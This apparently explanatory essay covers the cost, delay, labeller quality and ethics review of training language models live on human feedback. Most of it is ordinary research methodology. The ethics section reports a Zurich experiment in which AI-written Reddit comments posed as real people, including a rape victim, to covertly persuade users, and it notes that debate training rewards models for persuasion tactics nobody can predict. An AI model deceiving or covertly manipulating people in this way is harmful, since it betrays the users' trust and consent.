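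The paper ends by recommending collecting labels in batches, which Stiennon and colleagues did the following year. With batches, researchers don't need labels within minutes, so they have time to check them before the reward model learns from them, and they can test each part of the system separately. The paper also cites a 2016 dialogue experiment by Jiwei Li and colleagues, in which online and batched training performed about equally well in simulation.

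### How long the waiting takes

None of the three complaints was about waiting as such, partly because Ziegler's software always had at least 1,000 questions out with labellers. A loop that waits for every answer is much slower. Asghari and colleagues needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000, but their simulated person answered at once. Suppose people had made the choices, in the same batches of 64:

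20,000 / 64 ≈ 313 updates

The total wait is about 52 hours if each batch comes back in ten minutes, and 313 days, or about ten months, if each takes a day. Writing outputs and updating the models takes additional time.

More raters help up to a point. If it takes a minute to read a post and choose between two summaries, one rater needs 64 minutes for a batch of 64 comparisons and 333 hours for the whole study. Eight raters need 8 minutes per batch, or 42 hours in total, and 64 raters need one minute per batch, or about five hours. A sixty-fifth rater makes no difference, because every comparison already has someone working on it. Extra raters also don't help much if a labelling company takes a day to return each batch because it queues the work and checks it overnight.

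The other remedies are to send out several batches at once or to make each batch larger. If N is the number of choices, B the batch size, d the time a batch takes to return and k the number of batches out at the same time, the waiting comes to roughly

(N / B) × d / k

| Arrangement | Updates | Waiting if a batch takes 10 minutes | Waiting if a batch takes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 64, one at a time | 313 | 52 hours | 313 days |
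| Batches of 64, ten out at once | 313 | 5 hours | 31 days |
| Batches of 640, one at a time | 32 | 5 hours | 32 days |
| Batches of 6,400, one at a time | 4 | 40 minutes | 4 days |

The figures in the ten-minute column are based on the number of raters growing with the number of comparisons. At a minute per comparison, the last row of that column would need 640 raters. The last column is more realistic for a small team using a labelling company.

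Both ways of finishing in a month delay the policy's learning from raters' choices. With ten batches out, the policy writes each new pair before it has learned from the nearly 600 choices still with raters. With batches of 640, the lag is about the same by the end of each batch. This may be tolerable, since Lanchantin and colleagues' model performed only slightly worse when they refreshed the generating model every ten steps instead of every step, though a reward model did the judging there. The periodic algorithm of Asghari and colleagues had a much longer lag, retraining only after every 25,600 choices. On that schedule, a study with 20,000 choices would finish before the first retraining and so would be an offline study.

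Live training can take longer than offline training even when it needs fewer comparisons. Offline training can send out all its comparisons at once. At a minute each, 64 raters would get through 200,000 in about 52 hours, or seven working days. The live loop needs a tenth as many, but it would take ten months if it sent out one batch at a time and waited a day for each to come back.

### Paying for faster answers

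People paid to be on call can answer much faster than overnight. In *Crowds in Two Seconds*, Bernstein, Brandt and colleagues (2011) hired crowdworkers on retainer, paying them about half a cent a minute to keep a browser tab open while they did other things and to return when an alert sounded. For waits of up to five minutes, around half of the workers responded within two seconds. After a ten-minute wait only a quarter did, but a three-cent bonus for responding quickly raised that to 61%, with 74% back within three seconds. With waits of up to half an hour and no bonus, half never did the task.

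To have w workers at their screens within a given time, a researcher must keep w / p workers on retainer, where p is the share who respond in that time. A team that wants 64 raters within three seconds needs about 87 on retainer, but Bernstein and colleagues usually had 10 to 15 waiting at once. Ten raters would still finish 64 one-minute comparisons in about seven minutes, so a loop with ten-minute batches was probably possible on the crowdwork platforms of 2011.

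Fast recruitment doesn't make the work faster. The workers in these experiments clicked on verbs in a paragraph or chose between two pictures, which takes seconds, whereas judging a long answer or an argument takes minutes. Bernstein and colleagues also found that strict time limits put workers under stress and led to poor results. In their main application, workers picked the best frame of a ten-second video. A method that stopped as soon as the workers seemed to agree took 13 seconds on average, and a slower one with a separate vote took 45. The people who had shot the videos rated the fast method's pictures 5.8 out of 9 and the slow method's 6.6, although the ratings varied too much for a firm conclusion. A common fault of the fast method was stopping before workers had looked through enough of the video.

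*Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing* (2012) described existing real-time crowds as largely prototypes, built to show that the idea was feasible rather than to learn how it would work at large scale. An alignment study needs careful answers from the same crowd for days.

Asynchronous training, in which labelling and learning run side by side, is cheaper than keeping a crowd on standby. Both the 2017 and the 2019 loops worked this way. It has since become ordinary engineering, and Lambert's textbook has a section on asynchronous reinforcement learning systems. By keeping labellers on retainer and overlapping labelling with training, a well-organised team can probably cut the waiting to days, so delay is a weak reason to avoid live training altogether. Checking labels is harder to speed up, because a fast loop saves time partly by leaving less of it for someone to catch bad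 labels.

### Weekly rounds at large developers

Anthropic's 2022 assistant project collected almost the same amount of data as the delay example. Over about five weeks, crowdworkers made 22,000 comparisons of helpfulness while talking to models that the company replaced roughly once a week, so the labels fed into about five generations of models instead of 313 small updates. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this "online" but notes that the term usually means something different. Each week, the team mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained a new reward model and a new policy instead of continuing to train the existing ones.

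While the weekly collection was going on, the team ran most of its experiments on the earlier, fixed data. It also gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once. RLHF tends to make a model's outputs more alike, so using several versions kept the data more varied, and it let the team see which version people preferred. One type of model wrote a number of answers, often sixteen, and showed only those that the reward model scored highest. Crowdworkers reported that it was slow, and Anthropic raised their pay.

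To test whether the newer data was better or just more plentiful, the team trained two policies with identical settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. One set came entirely from the project's initial model. The other came in equal thirds from that model, the slow best-of-sixteen type and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is good evidence that comparisons of better outputs are worth more, and that a team can collect them without a live loop. It doesn't show how much the weekly updates contributed, because the best-of-sixteen data may also have helped. The paper adds that the crowdworkers probably improved during the project too.

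Meta worked on a larger scale in 2023, collecting 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches for the chat version of Llama 2. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last as Meta took on more annotators and they became quicker. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta had started with 1.5 million public comparisons and kept using them throughout. It used its latest models to write the outputs for new batches. The 14 batches led to only five successive RLHF versions of the model. As the models improved, their outputs became harder to compare, and annotators more often marked one answer as only negligibly better or said that they were unsure.

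These rounds are far from live feedback. When an annotator judged the last pair in Meta's final batch, the model that wrote it had not learned from any of the other quarter of a million comparisons in that batch. The rounds still take a lot of work, and *RLHF Deciphered* calls repeated rounds effective but "naturally expensive and time-consuming".

According to Lambert, data vendors still typically deliver weekly in late 2026, but human preferences now guide a smaller part of training. He divides a language model's later training into three parts: imitating example answers, learning from preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. The last part has no human delay because the program checks each result immediately. It is harder to establish how often the leading developers refresh their human judgements than it was for Llama 2,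 since much of this research, as Lambert notes, stays inside large technology companies. Companies with many users can go faster than once a week, and the company behind the code editor Cursor has reported a cycle of about five hours.

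## Budgeting for human answers: price, staff time and quality

At $18 an hour and a minute per judgement, the 20,000 judgements in the delay example would cost $6,000 in wages. Many university groups could afford that once. Comparing training methods costs far more, because people have to judge the new outputs from every live run. Wages are only part of the cost, since staff must organise the work and some of the answers are unusable.

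### The price of 400,000 judgements

Suppose a team wants to compare four live training algorithms, and runs each one five times to see how much the results vary by chance:

4 algorithms × 5 runs × 20,000 labels = 400,000 labels

That is about 6,667 hours of work, or $120,000 in wages. The recruitment platform then adds its fee. Prolific, where many academics find participants, charges universities and non-profits a third of what the participants earn and companies about 43%, according to Prolific's *What is your pricing?* A university would therefore pay $160,000. If the team throws out one answer in ten and pays for a replacement, the bill rises to about $178,000:

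400,000 × $0.30 × 4/3 ÷ 0.9 ≈ $178,000

This still assumes every run works. If a bug ruins one, repeating it costs another $8,000 or so. The figure also leaves out pay for the time people spend waiting for the next batch.

An offline study is much cheaper because all its runs can share one set of labels. Twenty runs on the same 20,000 labels need only $6,000 in wages, or nothing if the team uses a published dataset. Even the 200,000 labels that Asghari and colleagues' offline algorithm needed to match one live run would cost $60,000, half as much as the live comparison, and the team could reuse them in its next study. Live training therefore saves labels only in studies with fewer than about ten runs.

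The gap is far larger if an AI model does the judging. The price then depends on how much text the model reads and writes, measured in tokens. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 336 tokens for the posts in OpenAI's summarising dataset and 35 for the summaries, so a post with two summaries is about 400 tokens. If each judgement also needs 200 tokens of instructions and a 100-token reply that gives a reason and a choice, the model reads 240 million tokens and writes 40 million for 400,000 judgements. The table uses the late-2026 prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Pricing*.

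| Judge | Price per million tokens read / written | 400,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $44 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $96 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $3,520 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | $30 / $60 | $9,600 |
| Crowdworkers at $18 an hour, with Prolific's academic fee | – | $160,000 |

Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models anyone can buy access to, costs about a forty-fifth as much as the crowdworkers. If it reasoned at length, writing 1,000 tokens per judgement, the bill would be about $18,000, still a ninth of the human price. Anthropic also charges half price for requests that can wait, which suits offline labelling better than a live loop.

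These human prices are on the low side. Lambert puts a human preference label in 2026 at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and an AI label at less than a cent. At $1 to $10 each, the 400,000 human labels would cost $400,000 to $4 million. Lambert describes data that model developers buy from specialised companies, so the higher prices probably reflect longer conversations, trained workers and the companies' own staff and profit.

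### Why harder judgements cost more

The wage cost of a judgement is the hourly rate multiplied by the time it takes, and difficult material raises both. A layperson can compare two summaries of the beach post in a minute, but comparing two legal memos needs a lawyer, who has to read both and may have to look things up.

Prolific requires researchers to pay at least $8 an hour and recommends at least $12. People who train AI models for a living earned about $31 an hour on average in early 2026, with a range from $12 to over $200, according to *AI Trainer Salary* by Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to write and grade material for AI developers. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor's job postings in January offered from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts, and that Mercor claimed an average of $86. Mercor now gives an average of $90. Mercor has an interest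 in advertising high pay, but these rates are unlikely to overstate what a developer spends, because its customers also have to cover its margin.

| Labeller | Hourly pay | One-minute judgement | Twenty-minute judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker, Prolific's minimum | $8 | $0.13 | $2.67 |
| Crowdworker, Prolific's recommended rate | $12 | $0.20 | $4.00 |
| AI trainer, average | $31 | $0.52 | $10.33 |
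| Expert, Mercor's average | $90 | $1.50 | $30.00 |

A crowdworker's one-minute choice in the main example costs 30 cents in wages. A lawyer's twenty-minute choice between memos costs $30, a hundred times as much. An AI judge also costs more to use on long documents, but the increase is smaller. If the memos and the question total 10,000 tokens and the judge writes 1,000, Fable 5.2 costs 12 cents, about 14 times its price for the Reddit task.

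AI prices have also fallen quickly. OpenAI still sells the 2023 version of GPT-4, and labelling the Reddit comparisons with it costs a hundred times as much as with GPT-5.6 Luna. Lambert notes that the cost of human labour has stayed roughly constant while the models have improved. Developers therefore have less and less reason to pay people for easy comparisons, and the human work that remains is hard and expensive. Models are still weak at some of this work. On Harvey LAB, a benchmark of 1,749 legal tasks written by lawyers, Mercor lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 27.4%. A model that often fails at a task may also misjudge other models' attempts at it, and a low price per label doesn't make up for wrong labels.

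This is awkward for research on scalable oversight, which studies tasks that are hard for people to judge. A live study of how people judge Reddit summaries costs as much as a car or a small flat, depending on its size. At $30 a judgement, the same number of labels (400,000) would cost $12 million.

### Staff time

Running the study also takes staff time. One OpenAI team estimated that collecting data took about 60% of its effort. If two people who each cost $150,000 a year spend four months on this work, they add $100,000 to the budget, more than half of what the university in the example would pay for the labels.

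Much of this time goes into writing instructions. Labellers need to know what to do when a summary is accurate but dull, or when both answers are wrong, and Lambert describes these instructions as intricate, with long lists of special cases. Leaving something out can lead a model to learn the wrong behaviour. Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and their models learned to copy.

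The team also has to build the page on which people compare outputs. In a live study, this page has to show text from the current model and send each choice back to the training program, so the model must be available whenever labellers are working. Researchers know little about how the page's design affects people's choices; Lambert calls it "more of an art than a science". Prolific's standard screening filters, which select participants by details they have given about themselves, are free, but researchers who write their own screening questions pay everyone who takes them, including those who fail.

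A team can hand some of this work to a data company, but that also takes time. Lambert outlines a small contract of about $500,000 for six weeks of weekly deliveries. The first weeks are for calibration, when the buyer and the company discover what the instructions failed to cover, and the buyer should expect to discard more of those early batches. By week four or five, the data should visibly improve the model. A team without a working training system by then can only keep collecting data from a model it doesn't trust. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels they never used in a final model.

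New customers have further problems. Data companies have a limited supply of workers and favour large or famous buyers, and buyers must book work on mathematics or coding weeks ahead. Some companies have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard contracts often forbid the buyer to publish the data, which an academic team would need to do so that others could check its results. These conditions suit a large developer with steady demand for labels much better than a research group that needs one unpredictable burst of them.

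Choosing the wrong vendor can also make the results worse. Touvron and colleagues at Meta found that data from different vendors led to markedly different model performance. They also checked a sample of 180 written answers by hand.

### How often labellers agree

Inter-annotator agreement measures how often different people give the same answer to the same question. Suppose two labellers compare the same 100 pairs of summaries and make the same choice on 73. That sounds high, but two people tossing coins would agree on about 50. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

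κ = (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46

Perfect agreement gives 1 and coin-tossing gives 0.

Researchers on Stiennon's team agreed with each other about summaries 73% of the time, and their labellers, who had been carefully selected and trained, agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. In Anthropic's 2022 assistant project, which used crowdworkers with less supervision and open-ended conversations, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time (kappa 0.26). *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that most major RLHF papers don't report agreement when they describe their methods.

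If labellers disagree because of random slips, a team can reduce errors by paying several people to judge each pair. If one summary in each pair really is better and each labeller independently spots it with probability q, two labellers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 73% when q is about 84%. A majority vote of three labellers would then be right about 93% of the time, but it would triple the price, from $160,000 to $480,000 in the main example. Three votes may be enough. Meta had three annotators rate each pair in its final evaluation, after earlier tests with five made no significant difference.

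More votes don't help if raters disagree because they want different things. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists use shared instructions and a calibrated scoring guide to rate 360 AI-written replies to invented messages about mental health. The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than between the raters. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors they rated, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies concerning suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage.

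Their disagreement also had a pattern, with some raters consistently stricter than others by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, one put safety first, another wanted to keep the person talking, and a third paid most attention to cultural background. Averaging their scores would produce a policy that none of them holds. Three raters can't show how psychiatrists in general would differ, and they gave scores, which tend to vary more than choices between two replies. But the study is a reason not to assume that a $90-an-hour expert supplies cleaner labels than an $18-an-hour crowdworker. A team that buys expert labels should pay early on for several experts to label some of the same items, to find out how they disagree.

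### Better models make for closer choices

Labels also become less useful as training succeeds. Meta's annotators for Llama 2 rated each preference on a four-point scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better or unsure". Touvron and colleagues report that as the model improved, the share of labels in the lowest grade rose sharply and the share of clear preferences fell.

Reward models predict annotators' choices between nearly equal answers poorly, which shows how little those choices reveal. Meta's helpfulness model predicted annotators' choices 81% of the time when they had called one answer significantly more helpful, but only 55% of the time on near-ties, barely better than chance. The accuracy of Meta's safety model fell from 94% to 55% on the corresponding safety comparisons.

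Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if summary A scores one point more than summary B, a labeller picks A 73% of the time, and about 15 votes are enough to put A's lead two standard errors above chance, a common threshold. If A is ahead by only a tenth of a point, the labeller picks it 52.5% of the time, and reaching the same threshold takes about 1,600 votes. At 30 cents a vote, finding out which summary is better costs $4.50 in the first case and $480 in the second.

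A training team rarely needs to settle any one close pair, because choosing wrongly between two nearly equal answers does little harm. Touvron and colleagues say that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most. Many near-ties between two kinds of answer also show that the two kinds are about equally good. Still, to measure late improvements, a live study will need more labels per improvement than it did at the start.

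Meta tried to get more information from each comparison. To make the two answers differ more, it drew them from different versions of the model and varied the randomness of the sampling. It also trained the reward model to leave a larger gap between the two scores when annotators had a clear favourite. Using the strength of preferences in this way raised the reward model's average accuracy only slightly, from 62.5% to about 63%, but the extra information cost almost nothing to collect.

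Meanwhile, the average length of a conversation plus one of the two answers being compared grew from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last, because Meta asked for longer conversations. Meta also moved annotators from simple prompts to complex ones. Annotators got quicker, but they had nearly twice as much to read, and the two answers were more often hard to choose between.

### Workers who ask a chatbot

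Paying people for answers makes sense only if the answers come from people, and in 2023 there was good reason to doubt that they did. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimates that 33–46% of workers used a language model when asked to summarise texts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, then a standard source of crowdworkers. The estimate is based on the workers' keystrokes and a program trained to recognise AI-written summaries.

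*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that around 30% of crowd workers used a language model on a similar task. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but much alike, and the summaries of workers who had been asked not to use AI contained fewer of the important keywords. A researcher who only wants good summaries might therefore prefer the AI-assisted ones, but they aren't useful for finding out what people think.

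More recent results depend heavily on the platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people on each. Its checks flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. Two in five of the Mechanical Turk participants also came from closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination. The samples are too small to give precise rates, but the difference between the platforms is far too large to be chance.

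Surveys on Prolific suggest that AI use there is limited, though the figures vary with the question. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 6% of participants said they used AI to write answers or pick multiple-choice options. In another survey, of around 800 Prolific users, nearly a third said they had used a language model in at least some of their survey work, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The researchers promised those participants that admitting AI use wouldn't affect their eligibility for future studies, and the figure includes anyone who had ever used AI for a survey, not just those who used it routinely.

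People may not admit to using AI, and detection programs make mistakes. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) avoids both problems by matching Prolific records with ChatGPT histories donated by 408 weekly users. AI-assisted answers were rare and came mostly from a small number of workers, but the researchers who had commissioned the work routinely approved those answers. The method would miss help from other chatbots, and people who use AI to cheat may be less willing to donate their histories.

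AI agents that complete a whole study with no person involved are a separate worry. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, says the company tested 5,200 participants across ten platforms and found that agents made up at most 1% of participants on every platform except Mechanical Turk. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI could get through online surveys undetected, was unconvinced. He told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026) that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't verify it without access to the company's detection tool.

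None of these studies looked at people comparing AI outputs for hours at a time. Such work may be more vulnerable to chatbot use than a short survey. A labeller can paste two long answers into a chatbot, ask which is better, and submit the choice with a single click, which leaves no AI-written text to detect. The temptation is also greatest on long, difficult comparisons, which cost the most and for which researchers most want a human opinion.

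Because chatbot use is concentrated among a few workers, removing one heavy user from a live study may solve most of the problem. But in a small group, that person also supplies a large share of the answers. If ten labellers split 20,000 judgements evenly, one who always asks a chatbot supplies 2,000 of them. The team pays 40 cents each for labels it could have bought for less than a cent, and the model learns partly from AI feedback in a study meant to test human feedback. The 2026 evidence supports paying people on a well-run platform and checking them individually, but it no longer supports using Mechanical Turk for this purpose.

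### Whether fewer, better labels are enough

One argument against these budget concerns is that a study doesn't need hundreds of thousands of labels if the labels are good. For example, Meta trained Llama 2 on example answers before collecting any preferences for it. Millions of such examples were available from other sources, but Touvron and colleagues got notably better results by setting them aside and using a smaller number that Meta's vendors had written with care. They stopped collecting these examples at 27,540. Jafari and colleagues cite research in which about 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a particular field.

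However, those were mostly answers for a model to imitate. Preference labels have to show a reward model where good and bad outputs differ, including outputs that nobody would write on purpose, and Meta had the opposite experience with them. Its reward models were still improving at the end of the project, after more than a million comparisons, and Touvron and colleagues expected more comparisons to improve them further.

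Small numbers of preference labels have been enough for narrow goals. Christiano's team taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 labels, and Ziegler's policies learned to write cheerfully or descriptively from 5,000. At 5,000 labels per run, a study of two algorithms with three runs each is affordable. The 30,000 labels cost $9,000 in wages, or $12,000 including Prolific's academic fee.

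A team can also reserve people for the cases where a model is likely to be wrong. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. More labels from the same AI judge will repeat its bias, which even a modest number of human labels can correct. Lambert points to studies in which sending difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model gave better results on a broad set of tests than using either alone.

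That works well for building a model, but less well for finding out what live human feedback adds, because the tasks that need few labels may be the wrong ones to study. In Ziegler's experiments, for example, live training showed no clear gain on easily learned writing styles.

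## Getting the study through ethics review

A university team that has funding and labellers must still submit its plan to an institutional review board (IRB), the university committee that checks research on people, before starting if the labellers count as human subjects. Ordinary labelling often needs no approval, or gets it within a few weeks. Review is harder for research on how people's judgement changes while a model learns from them, which is one of the few questions that need a live loop.

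### Who counts as a human subject

The Common Rule, the US regulation on research with people, followed scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld treatment from 399 Black men with syphilis to watch the disease progress. The rule binds institutions that take federal money or have agreed to follow it. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) reports that virtually all US universities apply it to every study of people, whoever funds the work.

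*Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2023) explains how the rule applies to crowdworkers, which depends on three questions.

1. Is the project research? The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A study that compares training methods for publication qualifies.
2. Do the researchers get information by intervening or interacting with a living person? An intervention changes something about the person or their surroundings. An interaction can be mere communication, so sending a labeller two summaries and getting a choice back is enough.
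3. Is the information about that person, and do the researchers use, study or analyse it?

Most disputes concern the last question. When a labeller picks summary A of the beach post, the team uses that choice as information about the summary, not the labeller. But if the team also studies how the labeller's choices shift from week to week, it is gathering information about the labeller too.

Kaushik and colleagues defend this distinction by comparing crowdworkers with researchers. Researchers often label small datasets themselves, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves when they do. A crowdworker who does the same task should likewise count as part of the research team. Supplying useful information isn't enough to make someone a subject, since medical lab assistants also supply it and aren't subjects.

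The argument works well for tasks with a factual answer, such as marking the verbs in a sentence, but it is weaker for preferences. Shmueli and colleagues cite guidance from the University of Washington that asking people what they think about something usually yields information about those people, and RLHF annotators are asked for such opinions. Shmueli and colleagues add that labelling hate speech can reveal a worker's politics.

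A person is also a subject if researchers obtain private information that identifies that person. Shmueli and colleagues count a Mechanical Turk worker ID as such information, because it links to the worker's name and bank account. A web search for the ID could also turn up the worker's Amazon reviews. A team can avoid the problem by storing codes that nobody can trace back to the IDs.

Institutions disagree about what counts as human subjects research. Whittier College says that interviews about things, such as cafeteria menus, might not involve human subjects. Loyola University counts any project that will publish data from surveys, assessments or similar contact with people as human subjects research. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) reports that New York University considered crowdsourced dataset work exempt from its oversight, including experiments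 on how to collect the data. Kaushik and colleagues regard such experiments as clear cases of human subjects research.

Studies with human subjects can be exempt from most of the requirements. One exemption covers harmless behavioural experiments on adults who agree beforehand, if nobody can readily identify them from the records or if disclosing their answers wouldn't hurt them. Shmueli and colleagues expect the vast majority of crowdsourced language tasks to be exempt.

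Kaushik and colleagues say that researchers may not declare their own study exempt and that a board has to certify it. But according to HHS, the US health department, which oversees the rule, the regulations don't specify who decides. A university may let researchers fill in a checklist, file it and start the same day, though HHS advises against leaving the decision to researchers alone, since they have an interest in the answer. A team has to follow its own university's policy.

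### Three versions of one study

A team studying the summarising task could have workers label a fixed dataset, have them label the outputs of a model that changes daily, or analyse how the changing model alters the workers' judgements.

| Version | What the team analyses | On Whittier's narrow reading | On Loyola's broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | The summaries | Probably no human subjects | Probably human subjects |
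| Model that changes daily | The summaries and the model | Probably no human subjects, until the team starts to analyse the workers | Probably human subjects |
| Effect on the workers | The workers' judgements | Human subjects | Human subjects |

Changing the model every day doesn't by itself make the workers research subjects, because they still judge summaries. But a team running a live loop has to watch its workers closely. Ziegler's team needed to know whose answers were getting worse, and when. Removing a careless worker is ordinary management, but publishing a graph of how workers' accuracy fell as the summaries became stranger is research about the workers. A team could start doing such research without noticing, just by following up something odd in its logs.

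Kaushik and colleagues warn that a project's status can change when its research questions do, and they advise researchers to agree with their board beforehand on what would require a new submission. Asking afterwards is risky. Shmueli and colleagues found that when students want to turn coursework into research, the University of Michigan lets them apply to use data they already have, while Winthrop University refuses retroactive approval and may make them collect the data again.

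A study that analyses the effect on workers is almost certainly human-subjects research. The team would probably assign some workers at random to a model that keeps learning from them and others to a frozen one, then compare the workers' judgements. Intervening on people and then analysing how they respond is the standard case that the Common Rule was written for.

An ethics board approves a protocol, a written plan of what participants will see and do. A team using a fixed dataset can attach the texts, but a team running a live loop can't, because the model hasn't written them yet. In 2019, a bug caused an OpenAI model to learn to write sexually explicit text, which no protocol would have listed.

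The team can instead ask the board to approve limits: the allowed topics, a filter for disturbing text, a daily cap on each worker's reading, and a button that halts training. New outputs within those limits shouldn't need separate approval. The University of Arizona, for example, lets researchers add survey questions to an exempt study without review if the questions fit the approved purpose. The University of Virginia asks researchers to report any change that would end a study's exemption.

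Changes to the design itself take longer. The median amendment took two to five days at Indiana University in its 2025 fiscal year. At Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU), monthly medians ranged from 9 to 13 days in early 2026, according to its *HRPP Metrics for January* (2026). A team that changed its design five times and waited for approval each time would lose 10 to 25 days at Indiana and 45 to 65 at VCU.

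### How splitting a study can avoid review

Kaushik and colleagues found a loophole in the definition of a human subject. The definition requires that a researcher both obtain information about a person and use, study or analyse it. If one team collects the data and another analyses it, the definition may not apply to either team's work.

Several teams paid crowdworkers to write questions and other text, trained models on the results and released the datasets with anonymous worker codes. Geva, Goldberg and Berant then used these datasets to study the workers' habits, and trained a model to predict which worker had written a given text. The teams that collected the data didn't analyse the workers, and Geva's team never contacted the workers or had their names. If a single team had done both parts, it would have needed review, which would also have covered how it treated the workers while collecting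 the data.

One team can do the same thing with two protocols. Under the first, it collects all the data but analyses only the summaries. It then removes the names and submits a second protocol to study the workers. This second protocol involves no contact with anyone and no identifiable information.

Kaushik and colleagues propose closing the gap between teams by adding the word "releases" to the definition, so that anyone who plans to publish data that could answer questions about the workers would need approval before collecting it. For a single team with two protocols, they suggest that boards review related studies as a group. Researchers would then have to list their questions in advance, which they admit is difficult in a field where many questions arise only after the data is collected.

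The loophole makes released datasets more attractive. Someone who downloads the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues published has no contact with the labellers and, if the data doesn't identify them, probably has no human subjects. Data collection and analysis are harder to separate in a live experiment. A team could record a live training run and let others analyse the log later. But if the team assigns workers to different models to see how their judgement changes, it has designed its contact with them to study them, and postponing the analysis doesn't hide that.

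### Disturbing text and covert persuasion

Reading disturbing text can harm the people hired to do it. Shmueli and colleagues recount that the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets, had to arrange stress-relieving activities for people labelling broadcast news after some reported nightmares about the work. Alignment research often needs worse material than the news. In one study that Kaushik and colleagues describe, crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies so that researchers could train safer models. The workers may not have been human subjects under the Common Rule, so the risk to them didn't guarantee an ethics review.

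If the workers are subjects, the risk to them affects how much review the study gets. Boards can use a faster "expedited" procedure when the risk is minimal, meaning no greater than in daily life or a routine examination. Repeatedly reading violent or hateful text may pose more risk than that, and the study may then need full board review. Some developers use AI feedback partly to spare people this reading.

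Covert persuasion is a different kind of harm, and a 2025 scandal showed how review can fail to prevent it. According to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), researchers at the University of Zurich ran an AI experiment on Reddit from November 2024 to March 2025. They chose r/ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Decoder reported that AI models wrote 1,783 comments there without the users' knowledge. For some comments, a language model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

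The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. The Decoder found that they had falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

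According to Swissinfo, the university's ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024, along with three other studies that didn't use AI bots. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow Reddit's rules. The researchers went ahead without telling users and broke the forum's ban on AI comments. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee's decisions were "not legally binding".

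After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but judged the study's risks minimal. Reddit's chief legal officer announced legal action, and the team decided not to publish. The university then promised stricter review, including coordinating with online communities before such experiments, according to Live Science.

The committee had identified the main problems a year before the public did, but it could only advise. The US exemption for harmless behavioural experiments would not have covered this study, because it requires participants to agree beforehand.

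The Zurich team tested persuasion without training a model live, but live training can raise the same concern. In debate, for instance, training rewards a model for convincing its judge. Judges in such a study would at least know they are reading AI arguments and could agree to it, but researchers can't fully explain to them in advance which tactics the model will learn.

OpenAI also tested its models' persuasiveness with material from r/ChangeMyView, but it used a downloaded copy. The subreddit's moderators compared this favourably with the Zurich experiment because OpenAI's test involved no unwitting participants. A copy is safer, but it can't show how a forum user would have replied to a new argument.

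### What conferences ask for

Shmueli and colleagues checked 6,776 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020. Of these, 703 used crowdworkers, and only 14 of those (2%) mentioned an IRB review or exemption. None did in 2015 or 2016, and five did in 2020. The share with approval was probably higher, because a paper may not mention a review that took place, and some of the studies didn't need one. Still, the low count suggests that few researchers in the field thought they should tell a board about their labellers.

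There are no newer figures for the same conferences. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,603 papers published there and at related venues up to 2025. It found that reporting on labelling had improved, but the aspects it checked, such as pay, training and agreement, didn't include ethics review.

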